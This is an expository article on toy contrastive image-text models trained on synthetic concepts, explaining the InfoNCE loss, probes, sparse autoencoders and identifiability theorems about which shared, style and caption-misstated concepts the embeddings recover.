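# Toy contrastive image-text models trained on synthetic concepts with known structure

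## How contrastive image-text models work and what a known concept structure makes testable

A contrastive image-text model has two neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained together to turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. These models can search photos by text or sort pictures into categories without labelled examples of those categories. Developers also use them in image generators to connect words with pictures.

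It is hard to say exactly what such a model has learned, partly because nobody can list the concepts in 400 million pairs. Researchers have therefore trained much smaller versions on images and captions that a program generates. The program sets a few properties, such as which digit appears, its colour and its position. Each property is a concept (some authors prefer "factor"), and the experimenter knows its value in every image, how it correlates with the others and whether the caption mentions it. A toy model is one that is small enough, and trained on simple enough data, that one can state in advance what it should contain.

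### Two encoders and one loss

The image encoder is usually a convolutional network or a vision transformer. The text encoder is usually a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Each encoder outputs a vector in its own space. A learned matrix maps that vector into a space both encoders share, and scaling the result to length one gives the embedding of the image or caption. The similarity of two embeddings is their dot product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them because both have length one. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite directions).

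Training goes batch by batch. From $N$ pairs the model computes $N \times N$ similarities, of which $N$ belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatches. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

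This is the symmetric version of the InfoNCE loss. The left-hand fraction is a softmax that turns the similarities between image $i$ and all the captions in the batch into probabilities that sum to one, and gives the probability of the correct caption. The right-hand fraction does the same for caption $i$ against all the images. A lower temperature $\tau$ exaggerates the differences between similarities before the softmax.

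Suppose a batch has two pairs, and each image has similarity 0.8 with its own caption and 0.2 with the other. At temperature 0.1 the exponents are 8 and 2, so the right caption gets probability $e^8/(e^8+e^2) \approx 0.9975$ and the loss is $-\log 0.9975$, about 0.0025. The loss is the same for all four comparisons (two images, two captions), so the average is also about 0.0025. At temperature 1 the exponents are 0.8 and 0.2, the probability drops to about 0.65, and the loss rises to about 0.44. Giving both captions equal probability would produce a loss of about 0.69. With the same embeddings, then, separating the right and wrong pairs further can lower the loss by at most about 0.0025 at temperature 0.1, but by much more at temperature 1. Radford and colleagues let their model learn its temperature, starting from 0.07 and never going below 0.01.

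The loss measures only how well the model tells pairs apart. If the batch holds a red 3 and a blue 7, colour alone can produce the 0.8 and the 0.2, and the model need not encode the digit. The loss also stays the same when all image and text embeddings are rotated together, so no single coordinate has to stand for colour or shape. Anyone looking for a concept in the embeddings therefore has to look for a direction or something more complicated.

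### Superposition, the modality gap and the tools for reading embeddings

Superposition means encoding more concepts in a space than it has dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions can hold at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so with more concepts than that, some directions must overlap, and a reading along one also picks up some signal from those it overlaps. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this can still work when only a few concepts are present at a time, because the concepts with overlapping directions are then mostly absent.

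The modality gap is the separation of image embeddings and text embeddings into different regions of the shared space. Training doesn't necessarily close it, because the loss depends only on differences between similarities. In the example above, matching similarities of 0.3 and mismatching similarities of −0.3 would give the same loss of 0.0025. A model can therefore distinguish matching pairs from mismatching ones even if every image embedding stays some distance from every caption embedding.

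A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a known concept from the embeddings while the model stays fixed. Training the probe amounts to searching for a direction along which the concept's value changes. This requires labels, which come automatically with generated data.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no concept labels. It is a second, small network that rebuilds each embedding $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes coefficients, for instance $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ux + b)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and a decoder forms $\hat{x} = Dz + c$. Training makes $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while a penalty or a hard limit keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. Each column of $D$ is called an atom, and ideally each atom stands for one concept.

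Attribution methods divide a model's output among the parts of its input, often by following gradients backwards through the network. An image-text similarity score depends on two inputs, so the relevant methods are interaction attributions, which assign a share of the score to each pair of image region and word.

### Three kinds of testbed

Experimenters have built known structure into their data at three different points, and the choice decides what a result can mean.

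The most abstract testbed uses random vectors instead of pictures. In *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) treated the entries of each vector as concepts and passed them through two different random networks, one to produce the "image" and the other the "caption". Some entries went into both networks, some went into both but with occasional noise on one side, and some went into only one. Both networks were invertible, so each output preserved everything that went into its network. They then trained encoders with the contrastive loss on these outputs alone. Because the experimenter can set any dependence between concepts, the testbed is well suited to checking theorems about what the loss recovers. It cannot show whether an encoder that works on pixels learns colour more easily than shape, or what happens when a caption has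 to reduce a continuous shade to one of a few words.

Those questions require rendered images with template captions. Multimodal3DIdent, also from Daunhawer and colleagues, pairs rendered scenes of a single object with sentences about it, and the MAD dataset pairs coloured, deformed handwritten digits with lists of their attributes. Image and text encoders train on such pairs from scratch, so the testbed covers the whole path from pixels and words to embeddings, and the experimenter can delete a concept from the captions and observe the effect. The concept structure is known only for the data, so the experimenter can know that an image shows a blue 7 without knowing whether the trained encoder represents "blue" along any direction, or which one.

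Planted embeddings remove that doubt because they are made without encoders. The experimenter picks a dictionary of directions, switches on a few of them for each sample, and uses their sum as the embedding, so the true directions and their strengths are known. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) made paired image and text embeddings this way in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did it on a larger scale for the kind of vectors found inside language models, with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. If the concepts can be separated in the sums, a failure to find them is due to the method.

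Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails on data known to be sparse sums of directions is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing the test is weaker evidence, since data constructed this way do not show that contrastive training would produce such sums.

### Measures of recovery

For a concept with continuous values, such as position or hue, the usual score is R-squared:

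$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f-\hat{f})^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

Here $f$ is the true value and $\hat{f}$ is the prediction from the embedding. Perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Researchers also report R-squared, often called explained variance, for how well an SAE rebuilds the embeddings themselves, which is a very different claim. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 planted directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active in each sample. Three common types of SAE explained between 67% and 73% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions.

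Classification accuracy works for concepts with discrete values, such as digit or shape. It is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is one in seven for seven equally common shapes and higher when one value is much more common than the others.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well a method's image scores separate images with a concept from those without it. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept outscores a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting half. The AUC is 1 for a perfect detector, 0.5 for a score unrelated to the concept, and near 0 for a score that almost perfectly detects the concept's absence. In *TEVI*, Mahajan, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a toy digit model. They expected and found all three values: close to 1 for the attribute that belonged to an atom, about 0.5 for unrelated attributes,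 and close to 0 for the contrary attribute.

None of these scores shows whether a learned direction is the true one. When the true directions are known, one can compare each atom with each true direction by absolute cosine. Atoms come in no particular order, so this requires a way to match them to concepts. If each true direction is matched to its nearest atom, a single atom can get credit for several concepts. The stricter procedure, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso follow, pairs them one to one to maximize total similarity (the Hungarian algorithm does this efficiently) and reports the average over the pairs. Random directions give a baseline for this average, which is high in a low-dimensional space. For example, two random directions in a plane have an average absolute cosine of 0.64.

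An atom can have the right direction and still fire on the wrong samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also treat each atom as a detector for its closest concept and compute its precision (how often the concept is present when the atom fires), recall (how often the atom fires when the concept is present) and F1, the harmonic mean of the two. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that researchers can compute such scores against ground truth only on synthetic models.

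### A concept in the data need not be in the model

If an SAE trained on a toy model's embeddings has no atom for background colour, even though the generator varied it in every image, the model may have discarded the colour. In the simulations of Daunhawer and colleagues, a nonlinear regression on the trained embeddings predicted the entries that both sides always shared with an R-squared of at least 0.95. The R-squared was 0.00 for entries that only one side contained, so an interpretability method that finds nothing for those entries is correct.

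The data can also be the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two concepts always appear together, no method that learns only by reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

The opposite mistake is to blame the model when the method was too weak. Shi and colleagues give an example that can be worked by hand. Two independent concepts, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single dimension, which stores the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$. A simple nonlinear rule recovers both: a positive $h$ means that the first concept is present, and a negative $h$ means that the second is. The rule errs only when both are present, because $h$ is then zero, just as it is when both are absent. If each concept is present in a fraction $p$ of samples, the rule's R-squared is $1 - p/(1-p)$, or about 0.95 for $p = 0.05$. The best linear probe has an R-squared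 of exactly 0.5 however rare the concepts are, because half of the variance of $h$ always comes from the other concept.

Bereska and Gavves (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that if networks store concepts as directions, the failure of a linear probe suggests that the concept is absent. In the example, the concepts are stored as directions (+1 and −1), but a linear probe still does badly. The inference requires directions that hardly overlap, or enough dimensions for a probe to work around the overlap, and a toy model with a narrow embedding may have neither.

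It makes sense to run a flexible nonlinear probe first. Daunhawer and colleagues used kernel ridge regression, which can fit curved relations, for continuous concepts, and a small neural network for discrete ones. If such a probe scores at chance on one concept but predicts others well from the same embeddings, the model has most likely discarded that concept. This isn't certain, because a probe with too few examples or poor settings can miss information that is present, and the information may survive in an earlier layer and disappear only in the step to the shared space. If the nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the embeddings contain the concept, but not in a form that a single linear readout can use. If both succeed but the SAE has no matching atom, the problem is probably in the SAE, or in its assumption that an embedding is a sum of a few directions.

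A good score from a flexible probe is harder to interpret than a bad one because, as Bereska and Gavves warn, a good score may reflect what the probe itself can learn. A probe with access to colour and shape can compute "red cube or blue sphere" even if nothing in the model represents that combination. Randomly initialised networks already make many properties of their input readable, so an untrained encoder is a useful comparison.

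Correlations between concepts can also make a probe's results misleading. In one version of the rendered scenes, Daunhawer and colleagues drew the object's hue from a different third of the colour range depending on whether the object was on the left, in the centre or on the right. A probe can then predict hue with an R-squared of 8/9 from position alone, even if the embeddings hold nothing about colour. One can rule this out by testing the probe on images generated with hue independent of position.

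A probe also does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a concept on six levels, from "some decoder does better than guessing" up to an account that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. A probe supports only the two lowest. Identifying the true direction and showing causal use are separate claims. To show causal use, researchers must intervene by removing or changing the concept in the embedding and measure whether the similarity scores change as expected.

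## Recovering shared factors from rendered scenes and captions

Daunhawer and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions about the data, which concepts a contrastive model keeps and which it discards. Their proof covers inputs as different as images and captions, where each also has concepts the other lacks. They tested the result on random vectors and on the rendered scenes of Multimodal3DIdent. Because the theorem predicts what each probe should find, a score that differs from the prediction suggests that the data or the training violated an assumption.

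### Why pairs help

The underlying problem is older than CLIP. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover a list of hidden concepts $z$ from observations $x = f(z)$ alone, where $f$ is an unknown function that mixes the concepts. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that this is impossible if $f$ can be any smooth nonlinear function, even when the concepts are statistically independent.

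Suppose an object's size and brightness are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. Rotating the pair by 30 degrees gives two new variables, each a blend of size and brightness, which are also independent and standard normal. A renderer that took these blends as input and undid the rotation before drawing would produce exactly the same collection of images. The images therefore don't determine which pair is the real one. Concepts with other distributions have the same problem, because a nonlinear function can first transform them into normal variables.

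A second observation of the same scene removes much of this freedom. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) assumed that concept vectors are spread evenly over a sphere and that the two vectors in a pair are close together, with one distributed around the other in a bell shape. They proved that an encoder that minimises the InfoNCE loss with unlimited mismatched examples recovers the concept vector up to a rotation or reflection. However, few datasets have concepts spread so evenly.

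von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, dropped those assumptions about the distribution. They supposed instead that some concepts stay fixed within a pair while others may change, and let the concepts depend on one another. In exchange they got a weaker guarantee, which covers the fixed concepts as a group but not one by one. Their pairs were two edited versions of one picture, so the same function $f$ produced both. A renderer and a caption template are different functions, and Daunhawer and colleagues extended the theory to that case.

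### The assumed data

Their model sorts concepts into four groups. Content $c$ is identical on both sides of a pair. Style $s$ appears on both sides, but the second side may receive an altered copy $\tilde{s}$. The modality-specific concepts $m_1$ and $m_2$ each appear on one side only. Two mixing functions produce the observations:

$$x_1 = f_1(c, s, m_1), \qquad x_2 = f_2(c, \tilde{s}, m_2)$$

For each pair, only a random subset of the style concepts changes. Every style concept must have some probability of changing, since one that never changed would be content. Content concepts may correlate with each other and may influence style, as when an object's position affects its colour. The modality-specific concepts must be independent of everything else.

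The theorem also assumes that all concepts are continuous, with a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere, and that both mixing functions are smooth and invertible. Invertibility would fail if one object hid another.

The result concerns block-identification. An encoder $g$ block-identifies the content if its output is

$$g(x) = h(c)$$

for some invertible function $h$. In the words of von Kügelgen and colleagues, the output contains "all and only" the information about content. A sufficiently flexible probe can then recover every content concept, and two images with the same content have the same embedding whatever their style. But $h$ may mix the content concepts with each other in any invertible way.

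### The theorem and its proof

As the batch grows without limit, the contrastive loss comes to behave like the sum of two simpler terms. With negative squared distance as the similarity and a temperature of 1, Daunhawer and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{L}(g_1, g_2) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_1(x_1) - g_2(x_2)\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(g_1(x_1)) + H(g_2(x_2))\right]$$

The left-hand term measures alignment, the average distance between the embeddings of a matching pair. $H$ is differential entropy, which increases as the embeddings spread out more evenly. The encoders output points in an $n_c$-dimensional unit cube, where $n_c$ is the number of content concepts. By the theorem, any two smooth encoders that minimize this loss block-identify the content.

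Neither the alignment term nor the entropy term is enough on its own. Two encoders that always output the same constant have perfect alignment, and an encoder that spreads its outputs according to background colour can have high entropy. The proof shows in three steps that the two terms can reach their best values together only if the embeddings carry the content and nothing else.

The proof begins by finding the minimum. Alignment cannot fall below zero, and the highest entropy on a unit cube is also zero, which only the uniform distribution reaches. So the loss cannot fall below zero. To show that some pair of encoders gets there, let both read off the true content and replace each concept with a conditional rank:

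$$u_1 = P(C_1 \le c_1), \qquad u_2 = P(C_2 \le c_2 \mid C_1 = c_1), \qquad \ldots$$

This is the Darmois construction. $u_1$ is the percentile of the first concept, $u_2$ is the percentile of the second among cases with the same first concept, and so on. These percentiles are uniform and independent of one another, however strongly the original concepts correlate. Both encoders compute the same percentiles, so both terms are zero. Any other pair of optimal encoders must therefore also agree perfectly on matching pairs and fill the cube uniformly.

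If the image and caption embeddings always agree, they can depend only on content. If the image embedding changed with background colour, which the caption does not contain, varying the background alone would change the image embedding but not the caption embedding. The two would then disagree over a range of backgrounds that has positive probability, so the alignment term would be above zero. The same argument works for style because each style concept sometimes changes in only one member of an image-caption pair.

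The last step is to show that the encoders lose no content. Suppose $h$ folded the content space, so that different contents had the same embedding. Because $h$ is smooth, it would have to flatten out at the fold. Probability would concentrate there, and the embeddings would not be uniform. Since they are uniform, $h$ has no folds and is invertible. Daunhawer and colleagues take the general version of this argument from Zimmermann and colleagues.

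### Dependent concepts in the simulations

The random-vector experiments had five concepts of each kind, so each encoder received a mixture of fifteen. The mixing functions were invertible three-layer networks. The encoders were seven-layer networks with five output dimensions, trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 6,144 pairs. Each style concept changed with probability 0.75. Kernel ridge regression then predicted each kind of concept from the embeddings.

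Because a probe can predict style from content, Daunhawer and colleagues ran another test with encoders trained ten times longer. They shuffled the content vectors between samples after setting the style, generated new observations from the mismatched content and style, and retrained the probes. A probe that had relied only on content to predict style should then fail.

| Style depends on content | Correlations within groups | Content $R^2$ | Style $R^2$ | Modality-specific $R^2$ | Style $R^2$ after shuffling |
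|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No | Yes | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Yes | No | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

The results match the theorem almost perfectly, both when the concepts are independent and when style depends on content. The style score of 0.87 in the second case is consistent with the theorem because each style concept was a weighted sum of the five content concepts plus noise, with weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the noise has variance 1, content contributes about five times as much variance as the noise, and an embedding that held only content would predict style with an R-squared of around 0.8. Shuffling reduced the score from 0.87 to 0.03, so the encoders had kept almost nothing about style beyond what could be predicted from content.

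Encoders trained with correlations within the groups did respond to style. In the second row, style was independent of content, yet its score was 0.56 and was still 0.50 after shuffling. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute this to correlated concepts needing fewer dimensions. In their simulations with correlated content, three output dimensions were enough to predict the five content concepts almost perfectly. An encoder with five dimensions can use the other two for style and spread its embeddings further.

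That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't reconcile the result with the theorem. The theorem allows correlated content and still excludes style from every optimal encoder, so either training stopped short of the optimum or the finite-batch loss has a different optimum. Training for ten times as long made little difference.

The modality-specific concepts were the easiest to exclude, which makes sense because they carry no information about the other modality. An altered style concept still carries some information about its counterpart there.

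### Scenes and sentences

Multimodal3DIdent replaces the random mixing functions with a renderer and a caption template. Eleven numbers define each scene: the object's shape, its three position coordinates, its three rotation angles, the position of a spotlight, and the colours of the object, background and spotlight. The depth coordinate is the same in every image, so only ten numbers vary. A typical caption is "A lawn green cow is on the bottom-right of the image."

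The content consists of the three concepts that appear in every caption: the shape (one of seven, such as cow, teapot or dragon), the horizontal position (left, centre or right) and the vertical position (top, middle or bottom).

Object colour is a style factor. The image shows a continuous hue, while the caption gives the nearest colour name from one of three palettes, with 10, 148 and 949 names. The program picks a palette at random for each pair, so the same hue can get different names. In the main version of the dataset, the range of possible hues depends on horizontal position.

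Rotation, the spotlight's position and colour, and the background colour appear only in the image. The captions have one concept of their own, a choice among five sentence patterns.

Daunhawer and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional image network, and a four-layer convolutional text network together on 125,000 such pairs. They repeated the training with different numbers of output dimensions and ran nonlinear probes for every concept on each model.

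Shape and position were easy to read from the embeddings once they had three or four dimensions, which fits a content group of three concepts. The models mostly discarded rotation, spotlight and background at every embedding size. Object colour became readable in larger embeddings, but part of this result could come from position, so the researchers also made a version of the data in which hue and position were independent. In that version, colour was readable only in embeddings with more than four dimensions.

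Embedding size therefore affects which partly shared concepts a model encodes. Finding colour in a 64-dimensional toy model does not show that the captions name colour reliably, because noisy colour names may be enough for the model to learn it. A concept may be missing from a three-dimensional embedding only because more reliable concepts used up the space.

### Sentence patterns that should have vanished

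The probes identified the sentence pattern from text embeddings with 48 to 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%. This differs from the theorem's prediction that an optimal text encoder would discard the pattern, since nothing in the image depends on it.

Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to the pattern being discrete, whereas the theorem requires continuous concepts. Their follow-up simulations support only part of that explanation. When they made the modality-specific concepts discrete and kept the content continuous, prediction of the modality-specific concepts from the embeddings stayed at chance level, so being discrete was not enough for a concept to be encoded.

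Discrete content had a clearer effect. In simulations with five discrete content concepts and continuous style, the encoders also captured a good deal of style when each content concept had few possible values, and much less when it had many. The entropy term may explain this. Five concepts with three values each have 243 combinations, too few points to fill a cube evenly, so spreading each point out according to style raises the entropy. Ten values each give 100,000 combinations, which leave smaller gaps. The captions of Multimodal3DIdent have 63 combinations of shape and position, which would explain why colour entered the embeddings.

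This does not fully account for the sentence pattern, which, unlike colour, cannot help match a caption to its image. Probe accuracy may exaggerate the effect. If captions with the same meaning form a tight cluster and each sentence pattern shifts them slightly within it, a neural-network probe may learn to detect the shifts even though they barely change any similarity score. One could test this by measuring how much of the variance in the text embeddings comes from the pattern.

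A further experiment removed discrete concepts by pairing two renderings of a teapot, one in rubber and one in metal. Continuous position was the content and colours were the style, while object rotation and spotlight position each varied in only one of the two renderings. With independent concepts, the models recovered position and discarded style and modality-specific concepts at every embedding size. Rendered pixels therefore do not cause the theorem's predictions to fail. The discrete wording of captions is the more likely cause, but this experiment does not isolate it, because it also replaced the text encoder with a second image encoder.

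### Assumptions that training rarely meets

Applying the theorem requires knowing the number of content concepts, because the encoder should have that many output dimensions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues varied the number of dimensions in their simulations. With too few, the encoder learned a lower-dimensional mixture of the content, and with too many, it encoded style in the extra dimensions. Daunhawer and colleagues tried to estimate the right number by finding the size below which the loss on held-out data rises sharply. In the random-vector simulations, the rise clearly began below five, the correct number. On the image-caption data, where the true number is three, they could only narrow the estimate to between two and four.

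*Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proves a version that does not require knowing the size of the content group. It still requires knowing the total number of concepts behind each input. It also selects the shared dimensions with learned switches, which CLIP training does not have.

Ordinary contrastive training may do better than the fixed-size result suggests if it also learns the temperature, as CLIP does. In *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*, Gui, Ma and Ma (2025) paired vectors of 20 numbers that had two numbers in common and gave the encoders three output dimensions. The learned embeddings had an intrinsic dimension of two, meaning that two variables were enough to describe them, even if they lay on a curved surface. The temperature fell towards zero during training.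 A lower temperature penalizes any mismatch within a true pair more heavily, so filling the third dimension with unshared noise no longer lowers the loss.

Gui and colleagues also proved that this holds for optimal encoders in general, provided that perfectly aligned encoders exist that capture all the shared information. Daunhawer and colleagues kept the temperature at 1 in their simulations, which may be why spare dimensions mattered there. But the data in Gui and colleagues' experiment consisted only of numbers that were either shared exactly or not shared at all, with no style, so the experiment does not show whether a learned temperature would also keep out a concept like the loosely named colours.

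Other gaps concern training. The entropy term appears only in the limit of infinitely many mismatched pairs, so a real batch gives only an estimate of it. The proof describes encoders at the global minimum and does not show that gradient descent reaches it. When Daunhawer and colleagues added more style or modality-specific concepts, the encoders still encoded only content, but the loss fell more slowly. Real images have many such concepts, so the amount of data and training could matter a lot.

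The theorem also assumes that content is never wrong. If captions sometimes leave out the shape, shape becomes more like style. Later work, such as *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025), treats this case directly. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) proves block-identification for concepts that only some of several modalities share.

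### A recovered group can still lack a direction for each concept

Even if every assumption held, the theorem would not guarantee that each concept has its own direction in the embedding space. Suppose the only content is horizontal and vertical position, each spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that every scene is a point in a unit square. An image encoder and a text encoder that both output this point are optimal.

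Now suppose both encoders apply the same twist, which rotates points by 180 degrees around the centre throughout almost all of the largest circle that fits in the square. Near the edge of the circle, the angle drops smoothly to zero. The twist preserves areas, so the embeddings remain uniform, and matching pairs still agree because both encoders apply it. The loss is therefore unchanged, and a flexible probe can still recover horizontal position perfectly. But the best linear probe now has an R-squared close to zero (about 0.03 if the zone where the angle changes is very thin).

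When content concepts are correlated, a uniform embedding must mix them. Yao and colleagues point out that its coordinates are independent by definition, so they cannot match the true concepts one to one unless those are independent too. Suppose that captions stated the exact hue, which would make it content, and that the range of possible hues shifted as the object moved to the right. Under the conditional ranks used in the proof, the second coordinate would be the hue's rank among those possible at that position. Two different hues would get the same value if one was as low in the range on the left as the other was in the range on the right, so neither coordinate would match hue one to one.

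A sparse dictionary needs each concept to have its own direction, so *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) makes recovering the factors up to a linear transformation the first of three steps towards interpretable representations, before any sparse coding. Recovering them up to an arbitrary invertible $h$ is not enough for this step, because $h$ may be nonlinear.

Stronger assumptions can close this gap. In *Beyond DAGs*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the shared concepts are spread evenly over a sphere, as Zimmermann and colleagues had, but gave images and captions separate mixing functions and modality-specific concepts. They proved that the optimal image embedding is then $Az + b$, where $z$ is the vector of shared concepts as they appear in the image, $A$ is a rotation or reflection and $b$ is a constant. Under these conditions, each shared concept has a direction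 in the embedding, but finding it still requires working out $A$.

Trained encoders can also be simpler than the theorem requires. In the simulations of von Kügelgen and colleagues, linear regression predicted the content with an R-squared between 0.97 and 1.00, even when the concepts were dependent. A linear probe with labels would therefore have found a direction for each concept. An SAE has no labels, and every content concept was active in every sample of that data, so sparsity could not help it distinguish the true axes from rotated ones. When the five content concepts were independent and standard normal, every rotation had the same distribution, as with the blends of size and brightness.

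## Captions that omit or misstate concepts

The theorem of Daunhawer and colleagues assumes that captions always state the content correctly and that anything found only in the image or only in the caption, such as the background colour, is independent of everything else. Ordinary captions break both conditions. A person may write "left" for an object on the right, and will often leave out a banana's colour even though it depends heavily on the fruit. Later work relaxed these conditions one at a time.

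### Views that show different concepts

Yao and colleagues removed the independence condition and let the concepts influence one another in any way. They treat each input as a view that depends on only some of the concepts behind a scene. The content of a set of views is the concepts that every view in the set depends on. In their running example, six concepts produce four views. The first two views share four concepts, but all four views share only two. Encoders that minimize the same alignment and entropy terms as before recover the content as a group.

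Different sets of views give different groups of shared concepts, and these groups can be combined. Suppose one pair of views shares shape and position, and another pair shares shape and colour. Shape is the overlap of the two groups, so it can be recovered on its own. Position can be separated from shape only if the two are independent.

In simulations of the four-view example with independent concepts, probes predicted the shared concepts with an R-squared near 1 and the other concepts with one near 0. Yao and colleagues also trained on three views from Multimodal3DIdent (two related images and a caption). A single training run reproduced the earlier results for both image pairs and image-caption pairs.

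A caption that never mentions colour fits this scheme as a view without colour, but one that puts the object on the wrong side does not fit, because concepts shared by two views must have the same values in both.

### Two kinds of misalignment

*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, by Cai, Liu and colleagues, covers both errors. The image shows every concept that a caption could mention. Selection bias means that captions mention only a fixed subset of these concepts. Perturbation bias means that, for some concepts in that subset, the caption has a nonzero chance of replacing each true value with a random one, which can be any value the concept can take. These replacements change only the caption, so calling a black cat red has no effect on other concepts that depend on its colour.

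That leaves the concepts that captions always state correctly. Call them $r$. The theorem concerns smooth encoders $g_1$ and $g_2$ with as many output dimensions as there are concepts in $r$. If they minimize the alignment-entropy loss, then

$$g_1(x_1) = g_2(x_2) = h(r), \qquad \det J_h(r) \neq 0 \ \text{ for almost every } r$$

where $J_h$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $h$. Neither embedding depends on anything except the reliable concepts, and a small change in those concepts almost always changes the embedding.

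A small example shows why. Each scene contains a cup or a ball, in some colour, on the left or the right. Captions always name the shape correctly and never mention colour. One caption in five gives a position chosen at random, which is right half the time, so 90% of captions have the correct position. (The theorem requires continuous concepts, but the argument is easier to follow with discrete ones.)

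- **Colour.** A red cup and a blue cup on the left can both come with the caption "a cup on the left". Perfect alignment requires both images to have that caption's embedding, so they have the same embedding as each other.
- **Position.** A cup on the left sometimes comes with "a cup on the left" and sometimes with "a cup on the right". Its embedding must equal both, so the two captions have the same embedding. A cup on the right also comes with both captions, so it ends up at the same point.
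- **Shape.** No cup ever comes with a caption about a ball. Alignment therefore allows cups and balls to have different embeddings, and the entropy term favours spreading them out.

### How far the theorem reaches

The argument about position depends on perfect alignment, which InfoNCE does not require. Suppose left and right are equally common and the batch is very large. If captions give the correct position 90% of the time, using position can lower the InfoNCE loss by up to $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$ per pair, compared with $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if they were always correct. An encoder with spare capacity would therefore reach a lower loss by keeping position. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their loss and InfoNCE need not have the same minimum, even with unlimited batch size. The argument about colour is stronger, because a colour that is independent of everything in the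 captions cannot help match images to them.

An earlier version of the paper also claimed that $h$ is invertible everywhere. The current version claims only local invertibility and includes a counterexample. Suppose the reliable concepts are size and position, which are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1. Both encoders map each scene to a point on a disc, with size setting the distance from the centre and position setting the angle. As position goes from 0 to 1, the point circles the centre twice. The encoders then reshape the disc into a square, keeping the points evenly spread.

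Matching pairs agree and the embeddings are uniform, so the loss is at its minimum. But positions 0.2 and 0.7 have the same embedding, and even the best possible probe for position would have an R-squared of only 0.25. The proofs by Daunhawer and colleagues and by Yao and colleagues have the same problem, because they rule out folds but not maps that wrap around. There is no sign that trained encoders do anything like this. In the simulations below, even linear probes recovered the reliable concepts almost perfectly.

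### Simulations with ten concepts

The simulations used random vectors with ten concepts that captions could state, plus five specific to images and five specific to text. Cai and colleagues varied how many concepts the captions stated and, separately, how many they misstated. A misstated concept received added noise with probability 0.75. The embeddings had one dimension for each concept that the captions neither omitted nor misstated.

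One experiment combined the two errors. Captions stated concepts 1 to 8, but concepts 1 and 2 were sometimes wrong. Nonlinear probes on the image embeddings gave these R-squared values:

| Concepts | Independent concepts | Correlated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (sometimes misstated) | 0.00 and 0.01 | 0.68 and 0.57 |
| 3 to 8 (reliably stated) | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 9 and 10 (omitted) | 0.00 | 0.64 |
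| Specific to image or text | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Captions carried information about concepts 9 and 10 only through correlations with other concepts, yet a probe on the text embeddings predicted the two with an R-squared of 0.61, barely below the 0.64 for the image embeddings. The 0.64 therefore does not show that the image encoder kept the omitted concepts. The correlations were strong enough to explain such scores. With covariance matrices drawn this way, six of the ten concepts explain 60% of the variance of any other on average.

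The embeddings did not encode omitted concepts even when they had spare dimensions. When captions stated three independent concepts and the embeddings had five dimensions, the R-squared for each omitted concept was at most 0.04. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, by contrast, spare dimensions encoded style, which can still help identify a match.

### Photographs and rendered scenes

The next experiment used MPI3D-Complex, a set of 460,800 small photographs covering every combination of seven independent properties. Captions could state an object's colour, shape and size, the camera height and the background colour, but never the object's horizontal or vertical position. Cai and colleagues started with captions that stated only colour and added one concept at a time. In a separate series, captions stated all five concepts, but up to four were unreliable. Probes generally predicted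 reliable concepts well and omitted or unreliable ones poorly. When captions stated only colour, probes predicted it almost perfectly from embeddings with two to four dimensions, but the omitted concepts were hard to predict.

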